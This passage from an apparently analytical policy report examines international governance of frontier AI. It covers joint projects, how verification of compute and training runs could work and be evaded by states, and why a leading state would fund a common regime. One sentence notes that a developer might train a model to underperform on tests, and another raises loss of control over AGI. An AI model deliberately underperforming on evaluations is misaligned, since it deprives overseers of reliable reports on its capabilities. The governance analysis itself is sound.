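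Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments could be persuaded to agree to this. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing national bans, which could grow into a treaty. That has become harder since they wrote, because many models now exceed the limit and governments would have to take frontier development away from an established industry.

### Could the project become a world government?

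In *AGI and World Government*, a research note from January 2026, Forethought warns that the first project to build AGI might end up ruling the world without anyone having planned it. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers can make AGI do what they want, and the project's governing board has the final say over what that is.
2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows.
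3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage before anyone else can stop it.

If all three hold, the board decides what happens to the rest of the world. It could give back some of its power, but nobody could force it to.

If developers cannot make AGI do what they want, the danger is loss of control rather than world government. The second premise is a forecast that nobody can test yet. Forethought claims only that the evidence cannot rule out fast enough progress. The third premise is doubtful for nuclear powers, if Fearon is right about how hard they would be to disarm, but more plausible for other states.

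Building frontier AI jointly makes the third premise more likely to hold. A government can take over a private company that becomes too powerful. If one state runs the project, other states can threaten that state with war or refuse to supply parts for its chips. A consortium that includes the main chip-supplying countries is less vulnerable to an embargo and has fewer strong opponents, so outsiders have less chance of stopping it.

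Forethought replies that several democracies should run any project that may become a world government, because the others can resist a member that turns authoritarian. It also argues that the first agreement should expire after a fixed period, so that nobody has to design a permanent world government in a hurry. It would keep each country's share of the votes fixed, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating large numbers of digital citizens.

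The same note argues that admitting more countries matters much less than avoiding a dictator. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from there to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. This is a good argument against letting one person control the project, but it is much less persuasive to an Indian or a Nigerian, whose country would not be among the founders. Forethought would offer outsiders large benefits and promises to respect their sovereignty, but if its premises are right, outsiders could not enforce those commitments.

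### A monopoly has no outside critics

When several companies build frontier AI, each can test the others' claims, and a researcher who thinks one company is reckless can join another. MAGIC's scientists would have neither option under the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues. They would sign secrecy agreements enforceable with prison and could not work on similar projects after leaving. If the management hid a dangerous result, the member governments might not find out until much later. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

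A defender can answer that every additional developer is another possible source of disaster. If five independent companies each have a 5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 23%. A monopoly with a 20% chance, four times that of any one company, would still be safer than the five together. But this assumes that the ban on outside work holds, and it covers only accidents. Rival developers can make it harder for any one of them to seize power, a check that a monopoly would not face.

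MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would restore some scientific criticism but make the project somewhat less secure. Member states could also place their own experts inside the project. These experts would be more useful if they could report to their governments without the management's permission, but every such right would create another way for secrets to leak.

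### The undeclared run under joint development

If both states in the test case belong to a body like MAGIC, any large national training run is a breach, so inspectors need to establish only that the run is happening and how large it is, not its purpose. That removes much of the doubt that makes false alarms dangerous under mutual deterrence.

The harm the run could do depends on how many chips the members have handed over. Suppose that every state transfers the same fraction of its compute, and that to stay safely ahead, the joint body needs five times as much compute as any one state keeps. The body reaches that margin over the rival once members have transferred 43% of their compute, but the leading state still has as much compute as the body. To reach the same margin over the leading state, the body needs members to transfer 79%. Most of those chips would otherwise serve customers, so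 the body would also have to run much of the world's ordinary AI.

Under Forethought's plan, the rival may never have joined the project, in which case it would be breaking no promise. The project could then only deny it shares, cheap access to models and AI-related trade. This decision is not among those that need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could apparently make it alone with its 52% of the vote. Countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea could help block the deployment of a model they distrusted, but they could not stop the United States from punishing a rival on evidence they had not seen.

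## Verification: what can be checked, and how well

Whether states limit their AI projects or pool them, someone has to find out if a suspected training run is real. Monitoring means observing activity, for instance by metering a data centre's electricity use. Verification means comparing such observations with what a state has declared or promised, to judge whether it is keeping an agreement. Enforcement means stopping or punishing a state that breaks the agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that nuclear inspectors leave enforcement to others. The IAEA reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and governments decide how to respond.

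A chip with a built-in cap on training would both verify and enforce compliance. Whoever controls the cap could abuse it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### What each rule needs

Nuclear verification starts with states declaring how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes. An AI agreement could count chips in much the same way. But a chip in its declared location could still be used to train a forbidden model, so counting chips is not enough to verify compliance with most rules.

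| Rule | What inspectors must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay in declared places | How many chips a state has, and where | Chips that the state never declared |
| Training runs stay below a limit | How much calculation went into each model | Adding up work spread over many sites |
| A data centre only runs finished models | What its chips are calculating | The same chips can also train models |
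| Certain research does not take place | What staff and AI agents are working on | A few people with little compute may be enough |

Baker and colleagues break verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the declared work, and that these models have the properties their developers claim. They must also account for all the chips in known data centres, and make sure that no hidden data centres exist. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part, so if inspectors catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, it faces a 20% chance of being caught. It might also cheat a little in several places, with each violation too small to notice.

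The methods Baker and colleagues study are meant for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Harack, Trager and colleagues make more pessimistic assumptions in a University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They suppose that developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Pooled projects are already easy to verify, because the members run them together. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to check.

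The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more hopeful. It lists how much compute there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and use among the things states can verify today or in the near future. That may be right when an operator cooperates, but a treaty also has to work when a government is trying to mislead.

### Counting chips and watching buildings

Verification methods differ in how much cooperation they require from the state under suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into those a country can use alone, those that need access to another country's sites, and those that need an agreement about hardware.

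States could begin a chip register like Belfield's fairly soon, giving each new chip an identity at the factory and requiring owners to report every sale and move. The register would show how much compute each state has and where it is, but nothing about the models. It would also miss any chip that was never registered. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres in 2026, and about 200 million by the end of 2028. If one per cent of the 2026 total were unregistered, that would be 200,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under six days at full efficiency.

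Timing a chip's replies to signals from a known place could also help to verify its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes an American bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. A House committee passed it in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill contains a version of it. A treaty between equals would also need to track the chips that stay in the United States.

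Electricity use and heat can be detected from a distance. Large training runs draw high power steadily for weeks, and infrared cameras can detect an undeclared data centre by its heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and puts rough power monitoring in the first category. Such monitoring reveals little about a site beyond its size and activity. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they produce false alarms.

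Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software trained on such data, including power use and network traffic, has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that accuracy, a data centre with 10,000 jobs a month would still get about 500 wrong labels. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work.

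Inspectors can check more on site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the equipment by hand. This needs trained people but no new technology, so it could start early. However, it only covers sites the inspectors know about, and it is the most intrusive method, since an inspector may see code, customers' data and the layout of the site.

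### Checking what the chips calculate

In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data. A network tap intercepts this traffic, which can show whether the chips are doing the declared work. Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused effort. The devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in an older chip factory and test them. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest versions would require redesigned equipment next to the chips.

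A tap with full access would see everything, including the model. Harack and colleagues therefore combine it with a way to check the traffic without handing it over. With random sampling added, which *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses to limit the extra work, the procedure would run like this:

1. The tap turns each batch of data into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment. The code does not reveal the data, but practically no other data would produce it.
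2. The state gives the codes to the inspectors and keeps the data.
3. The inspectors choose some of the codes at random.
4. The state brings the matching data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
5. Machines there confirm that the data fit the codes, repeat the calculation, and report only whether it followed the rules.

The state has to fix its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will pick. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they find at least one false record is

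1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of a data centre's records are false, checking 36 at random gives a 30% chance of finding at least one false record. Checking 100 gives a 63% chance, and checking 300 gives 95%. The sample can be small even if the data centre is very large.

Sampling cannot detect work that never entered the records. Sensors can partly fill this gap, because a power meter gives an estimate of the chips' total computation. If declared jobs account for only 80% of that, the operator has to explain the rest. But a small violation could fall within the margin of error, and inefficient chips can produce a discrepancy even when the operator is honest. Repeating a calculation to check it is also difficult, since the same model may give slightly different results on different machines. Baker and colleagues list these among the problems that still need research.

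### Building the check into the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case together with the kind of processor that could carry a mutual veto. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which would sign records of the chip's work and combine them with records from other chips. A state could then prove that it trained a model with less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or how it trained the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret signing key so that nobody could use the key to make false claims.

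The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed regular updates, perhaps every three months. Anyone could examine the processor's design. Petrie and colleagues describe it as a substitute for a trusted third party, because the great powers are unlikely to agree on an institution they all trust.

Few other methods would show as much about compliance as on-chip metering while revealing so little else, but it will take the longest. Ansari finds it technically plausible but without a working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it, or five and a half to eight years in total. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. The added hardware would take up little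 space. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together equal at most 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The obstacle is trust. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese buyer could not rule out a hidden function in an American one.

Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", in which two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think this could allow verification to start fairly quickly on part of the world's compute. Older chips would still need external devices or replacement. Even perfect hardware would not make tests of a model reliable, since a developer might train the model to do badly on them.

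Ansari's survey finds that the verification methods most useful for a treaty are generally the least mature. Delay in developing them matters because chipmaking is now concentrated enough for a few governments to require new hardware, and this may not last. Ansari proposes that tampering with the hardware should leave evidence, the standard nuclear inspectors apply to their seals, and does not think the hardware has to be impossible to break.

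### People who know

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification depend on people instead of devices: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. States could use all three now. A whistleblower might reveal far more than a violation, so the programmes would have narrow, confidential reporting channels. Intelligence services do not need the monitored state's permission, but they may be unwilling to show other governments their evidence.

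How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a project. If a secret project employs 50 people and each has an independent 2% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 64%. With ten people it is 18%. A government that picks loyal staff and watches them would be less likely to be exposed than these figures suggest. Harack and colleagues would therefore use whistleblowing alongside other methods rather than rest an agreement on it. Rules about research may have to rely on it anyway, because a few people with a new idea may need hardly any compute until they are ready to train a large model.

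### Disclosures by companies

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, proposed that AI companies regularly report what they use their compute for and that outside auditors check the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). They proposed this as a first step that does not need a treaty.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure for reporting how a company uses its compute. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person responsible, and the model or data involved. It converts hours on different types of chips into a common unit and separates work that makes AI more capable from everything else. It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects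 it classed as harmless. An auditor checks the result. In the paper's invented example, a company at first uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable. Under a slowdown, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

The auditor has to confirm that the compute on record follows the claimed division, and that there is no other compute. Lifland argues that the second check is necessary for almost any limit, including limits that aren't on compute. For example, if a company must wait six months before using a new model for its own research, it could use chips the auditor doesn't know about to break the rule. He wants to slow research as well as training, because otherwise new methods would accumulate unused and could be stolen or allow a sudden jump when training resumed.

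Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that further measures could keep the error at about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. The figure comes from their analysis, not from trial audits. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a limit of 20% might be using 26% for the restricted research. That may be tolerable in a rule meant to slow progress, but it would not be in a ban on large training runs, because 6% of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, enough to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days at full efficiency.

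They also admit that nobody has a sharp definition of research that makes AI more capable. A company under a limit has an incentive to classify doubtful projects as harmless, and its staff may do so without consciously lying. Legal liability would help within a country, but it helps less between states, because a government that wanted to cheat could order a company to file a false report and then protect it from prosecution.

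### How much detection is enough?

Suppose that a state gains 3 by cheating if nobody notices, and loses 7 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth

3(1 − d) − 7d = 3 − 10d

which is negative when d is above 30%. A fairly poor system would deter this state. But the sum assumes that punishment follows. If other governments punish only half of the violations they detect, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain, detection has to exceed 60%.

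Several imperfect checks can together catch most violations if they fail independently. If three independent checks each catch half of all violations, all three miss only one in eight, so together they catch 87.5%. If they always miss the same violations, together they catch only 50%. Either rate would deter a state that would gain 3 by cheating undetected and lose 7 if caught, because any chance of detection above 30% is enough. If the loss stays at 7 but the gain is larger, a 50% chance of detection deters only a state that would gain less than 7, while an 87.5% chance deters one that would gain less than 49. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage might value it at far more than 49. Verification that is good enough for a rule on testing models may therefore be much too weak for a ban on superintelligence.

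Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent. This claim is more convincing for declared data centres than for hidden ones. A hidden data centre would contain no taps or sensors, and whistleblower programmes and interviews would both depend on the same few people. In the test case of the undeclared run, a rival that used a declared site would have to explain missing chip-hours. If it used a secret site, the leading state could rely only on gaps in the chip register, satellite images and spies.

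### Plan A's figures

The AI Futures Project says verifying Plan A is feasible. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it expects about 99% of the compute that matters for AI to be in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and checks would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) estimates that the technology would take one to two years to develop, and that it would be about ten years before a secret project could use compute that nobody can track.

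The cost estimate is the easiest to believe. Verification is estimated to cost between $10 million and $100 million for a data centre worth $10 billion, and external devices can use cheap, older technology. Harack and colleagues point out that states may also have to accept slower computing or weaker security to gain more certainty.

The 99% figure describes compute that governments could declare, but a state planning to cheat would choose not to declare it. The uncertainty about how many chips have been smuggled into China is by itself several times larger than 1% of the world's chips. Kokotajlo answers that a covert project would fall too far behind. That is reasonable while the open projects are advancing, but weaker for the years in the mid-2030s when they would stop advancing under the plan.

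One to two years is far too short for new on-chip mechanisms if Ansari's figures are right, but it could be enough for network taps and other external devices. Critics doubt that even the external devices could be ready in that time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers checks that would let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones. It finds that nobody has demonstrated a version good enough to slow training substantially, and leaves open whether a quick solution is feasible. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is more confident and points to a growing field with pilot systems. Pilots can show that a device works, but not yet how well it would withstand a government with years to defeat it.

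*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a joint slowdown is already technically possible and lacks only political will. That could be true of a modest slowdown with inspectors in every large data centre, because some cheating would be tolerable. For a long halt, the evidence better fits Harack and colleagues' estimate that a few years' hard work is still needed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, but they want governments to develop verification now because their preferred way of slowing down would require preparation.

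### Why an honest state may refuse

A state that intends to keep an agreement may still have good reason to turn inspectors away. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to make the inspected state less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

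Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to each of two states, and neither will sign unless it can detect at least 30% of the other's violations. Brief visits would detect 20% and expose secrets worth 1 to the inspected state. Full access would detect 80% and expose secrets worth 5. Brief visits detect too little, and with full access each state would lose more than it gains from the agreement, so there is no deal, even if both states are honest. A new method that detected 60% and exposed secrets worth 2 would leave each state with a net gain of 2.

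Verifying AI agreements could create serious security risks. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a rival trains its models, what its armed forces use them for, and which cables or cooling pipes a saboteur should cut. Copying a model would be worse, because the thief could start using it at once. States that threaten to sabotage each other's projects could also use a full list of data centres to choose targets.

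Commitments and a neutral data centre would reduce what inspectors see. Governments can also keep AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that inspections do not expose it. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could examine and seal before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. Inspectors would still have to monitor the containers without revealing their location.

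The devices also create a security risk, because a network tap that a rival helped to build would have access to a state's most sensitive traffic. Joint manufacture and open designs are meant to address this risk. But neither government has reason to trust the other's assurances, so their security services would probably need years of testing before they agreed to use the devices.

### Who gains if everyone complies

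Verification can show that two states are keeping a rule, but not that the rule affects them equally. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If the United States limited its companies' compute or research methods, it would lose part of its lead, though probably not all of it. If the companies instead kept developing models but delayed their release, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and the gap might widen. An auditor could confirm compliance with either rule, but the effect on the gap would still depend on how fast ideas leak, which data-centre meters do not measure.

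Verification can itself change who is ahead. Plan A's open research, for example, would help others catch up. A leading government might therefore prefer a regime with worse information but fewer leaks.

Even with exact figures, the two governments could make opposite complaints about an agreement. Suppose China is six months behind the United States, and auditors confirm that both countries have halved their rate of progress. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs twelve months to reach the current American level. Beijing could say the agreement had doubled the American lead, and Washington could say the United States had gained nothing from it.

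## Why a leading state would pay for a common regime

Somebody has to pay for inspectors, monitoring devices and sanctions against states that cheat. If the regime limits frontier AI itself, the leading state also gives up part of its lead. The risk of a catastrophe then falls for every state, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because nobody can exclude others from it and one state's benefit leaves no less for the rest.

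### The missing stabiliser

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country paid for a public good that the world economy needed. One country had to keep its market open to goods nobody else would buy, lend abroad in bad times and supply cash in a panic. Britain had done this until 1913. By 1929, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't", as quoted in Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*.

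Political scientists developed the argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and stable economic order is most likely when one state is dominant. Webb and Krasner (1989) explain in *Hegemonic stability theory* that a small or medium-sized country waits for others to contribute because it knows its own contribution will hardly affect the outcome. They add that a dominant state gets so much of the benefit that it gains even if it is the only contributor.

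Suppose a regime is worth 100 to all states together and costs 30. A state will pay the whole cost alone if it captures more than 30% of the benefit, because it then gains more than it spends. A state that captures 50% gets 50 and ends up 20 better off, while a state that captures 25% would lose 5.

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes this kind of benevolent hegemon from a coercive one, which makes others contribute. If the state with 25% could collect 10 from the rest, its cost would fall to 20 and it would go ahead. But a state with 50% might collect 40, leaving the others with only 10 of their 50 in benefits. They would still be slightly better off than with no regime, so they might put up with it. John Conybeare argued in 1984 that dominant states may have the most to gain from exploiting weaker ones. Joanne Gowa replied that concern for their long-run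 reputation could restrain them.

### Two states can pay together

Snidal mainly objects that the theory assumes states cannot act collectively. If two states each capture 25% of a total benefit of 100 and split the cost of 30, each is 10 better off. In his models, the decline of a hegemon can even lead to a better and fairer result.

Suppose enlarging the regime raises its total benefit by 60, to 160, and its cost by 35, to 65. A hegemon that receives half the benefit would not pay for the enlargement, because it would gain only 30. Two states that receive 35% each would together gain 42, and they would share the cost of 35.

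Whether two states cooperate depends partly on whether a half-funded regime would give them any protection. If the regime in the first example works only when both pay, a state that withholds its 15 gets no protection, so it will pay as long as it expects the other to. But if half the money buys half the protection, each state's 15 brings it only 12.5 in benefits. It would then rather let the other pay and gain 12.5 than share the cost and gain 10.

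Repeated interaction can solve this. If one default ends the cooperation for good, a state that defaults gets 12.5 once instead of 10 in every round. Sharing is then at least as good as defaulting if the chance of another round is 20% or more. If a single round of cheating brought an advantage worth 100, that chance would have to be at least 90%. A secret bid for superintelligence looks more like cheating for the larger advantage, so two states that could easily share the cost of a hotline or a testing centre might still fail to sustain a ban.

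Two leading states would also each need to know whether the other was contributing to the regime. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a small group of great powers can act as the stabiliser, but only within an institution that makes collaboration possible. Without one, the group's members have poor information and break their promises when it suits them.

### When the founder declines

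Early supporters of hegemonic stability theory predicted in the 1970s that the open world economy would decay as American power declined. Webb and Krasner found that American output fell from 58% of the total for the OECD's industrialised countries in 1953 to 40% in 1970, but was still 40% in 1986. Trade kept growing faster than the world economy. Either the United States still had enough power to support the order, or the order needed less support than the theory implied.

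Robert Keohane took the second view in *After Hegemony* (1984). He had already argued, in *The demand for international regimes* (1982), that states want regimes because agreements are hard to reach without shared rules and reliable information. Once a regime supplies these, its members have reason to keep it, even if the state that founded it has declined. Suppose that, of the total cost of 30 in the first example, 25 is for setting up the regime and 5 is for running it. A state then needs more than 30% of the benefit to found the regime alone, but only more than 5% to keep it going.

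Most of the work of inspection comes at the start, in developing the devices and training the people. A limit on frontier development, by contrast, would require the leading state to give up some of its lead every year, so it would have to keep deciding whether the regime was still worth it.

A less flattering explanation of why the post-war order lasted is that the United States was serving its own interests. *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony* (Russett, 1985) argues that much of what the United States supplied was never a public good, because it particularly benefited the United States, even though other countries got some use out of it.

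### How Washington and Moscow held back the bomb

Nuclear nonproliferation is a better test for AI than trade, because the regime had to keep a dangerous technology from states that wanted it. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, surveys seven decades of American policy and finds that Washington used treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to "friend and foe alike". It wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and remain free to act abroad. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, quotes Gavin's remark that global security and other public goods "may be welcome by-products". This is roughly what the theory would predict for a state that receives a large share of the benefit and can therefore support a regime out of self-interest.

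Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether American sanctions worked, using a new data set of sanctions, an analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and detailed studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes. He finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred governments from starting programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. States that depended on the United States for trade and defence had the most to lose. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

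When the threat of sanctions works, no sanctions are imposed, so its success is easy to miss. Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea for fear of sanctions, while the other five proceed despite being sanctioned. Counting only the sanctions imposed would show five failures and no successes, although the threat stopped 15 of the 20.

South Korea and Taiwan did give up programmes they had already started. This probably fits Miller's finding, because both had begun before the American threat of sanctions became credible, and both relied heavily on American protection. But some of the restraint that Miller credits to sanctions may be due to that protection, since a country with American troops on its soil has less need of its own bomb. The distinction matters to a leading state because an alliance costs far more than a threat of sanctions.

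The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to negotiate and enforce the NPT. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) documents this cooperation and models the two superpowers as something like a cartel. Each wanted the other to share the burden, and feared that the other would take advantage if it acted alone. The Soviet Union could, for example, have courted an ally that the United States had just punished. Coe and Vaynman also use a data set of superpower reactions to states that did not join or comply. The evidence supports their model, which implies that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

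Coe and Vaynman add that even two superpowers can coerce only a few states before the effort outweighs the benefit, so most states have to comply voluntarily under the treaty's bargain. Suppose two powers together gain 50 from the regime, and forcing one state to comply takes away 5 of that gain. With six holdouts, they lose 30 and keep 20. With eleven, they would lose 55, and the regime would no longer be worth enforcing.

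The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in the forum that Maddux introduces, thinks both studies understate the importance of the wider Cold War. In his view, the superpowers reached agreement because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms and because Moscow worried about West Germany. He also argues that other strategic aims took priority when they conflicted with non-proliferation. Pakistan is the usual example. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

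This is good evidence that one or two dominant states will make sacrifices to restrain others, but much weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices to restrain themselves. Neither superpower had to give up its own arsenal to keep South Korea or West Germany from building one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the United States and China agreeing to keep everyone else away from the frontier while both continued to advance. Even that may be difficult now. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that great-power competition is eroding the nuclear regime that superpower cooperation used to support.

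### What would make it worthwhile for AI

A leading state would have reason to fund and accept limits on frontier AI under four conditions. It must face much of the risk. The protection must be worth more to it than the running costs and the part of its lead it gives up. Others must be unable to evade the limits soon. And its domestic politics must allow it to take part.

In a hypothetical case, the protection is worth 50 to the leading state, the running costs are 10 and the lost part of its lead is worth 20, so the state has a net gain of 20. If others can evade the limits so easily that only half the protection remains, the state would give up 30 for protection worth 25, and it refuses. It also refuses if the lost part of its lead is worth 45, because it would then give up 55, which is more than even full protection is worth.

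The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute, so an accident involving frontier AI could well start there. Even the White House and the American companies acknowledge some of the danger in their September 2026 accord, which lists biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and models that hack into systems in ways nobody intended.

But because so much of the danger is domestic, Washington could also reduce it without a treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the American government could order its companies to slow down today with hardly any preparation. One option would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old.

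A government that had already slowed its own AI developers through domestic rules would lose little further progress by joining a common regime, and binding its rivals to the same pace would offset some of what it had already lost. Domestic rules could therefore make an international regime easier for the leader to accept, though a rival that saw the leader slow down anyway would have less reason to sign.

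Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker models to distil and less to steal, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. This seems right as long as Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, but less so as they find more methods of their own.

American policy is inconsistent about how much the lead in AI is worth. The National Security Strategy claims that AI "will decide the future of military power", which implies that almost nothing would justify giving up the lead. Yet President Trump's willingness to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China suggests that he would accept a shorter lead in exchange for revenue. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by two scholars who favour a less interventionist foreign policy, argues that a rival's progress matters only if the gap grows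 large enough to threaten American security. It adds that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States safe in any case. If so, Washington would lose little by accepting limits on AI. But the paper uses this argument to recommend lighter rules at home, so that American companies can grow. A government that took its advice might be relaxed about China and still refuse any limit on its own developers.

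**Evasion.** Most countries depend on the United States for advanced chips, much as South Korea and Taiwan depended on it for defence. If Miller's finding carries over, a credible threat to cut off their chip supply would deter most of them from starting a forbidden project. The most important exception by far is China, because Washington has little left to withhold from it. China therefore has to share the burden of maintaining the regime, as the Soviet Union did. Better algorithms let small projects do more each year, so the longer Washington waits, the less protection the regime can provide.

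### Washington after the election

The Trump administration has rejected binding rules on frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord instead. According to the National Law Review, the accord says each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

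The accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise, and lets the companies choose their auditors and keep the reports to themselves. It does say that turning the steps into law might make sense over time. For now, it shows that the government will support measures that barely reduce the American lead, but gives little evidence of whether it would accept a larger reduction.

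Five weeks later voters elected a Congress that may want more. According to Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who favours slowing AI development, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so united Democrats would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get them. Several Republican senators already want action, and in polls he cites, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, would keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

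A presidential veto is much harder to overcome. Overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin doubts that strong rules could get this support without another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face break-in. A treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress cannot negotiate one if the president does not want it.

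Congress could still attach provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin considers better protection against model theft, tighter export controls on China and action against chip smuggling the most popular measures in both parties. All three would protect the American lead, and he argues that export controls would also give Washington more leverage in a later negotiation. He thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports might also win very large majorities. These two measures would do more for a common regime, because the new incident channel with Beijing depends on such reports.

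Congress has led on enforcement before. CNAS (2019) credits a series of laws, starting in the 1970s, with making American sanctions against nuclear programmes credible by requiring penalties even when a president found them inconvenient. Those laws punished foreigners, whereas rules on frontier AI would fall on some of the country's largest companies. However, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to support an international effort to pace development.

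### Too far ahead to stop

A large lead may make a state less willing to bear the burden of limits. In the world Kindleberger described, the regime made the hegemon stronger. Webb and Krasner describe a second, security-focused version of the theory, in which a dominant state promotes open trade because trade raises its income and political power without endangering it. A limit on frontier AI would instead require the dominant state to hold back the technology that makes it dominant.

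Suppose again that a regime gives the leading state protection worth 50 and costs 10 to run. Without the regime it would race, with a chance w of winning dominance worth 100. Supporting the regime is better if

50 − 10 > 100w

or if w is below 40%. A state that sees a one-in-five chance of dominance will pay. A state so far ahead that it sees an even chance will not, although it has the most power to make a regime work.

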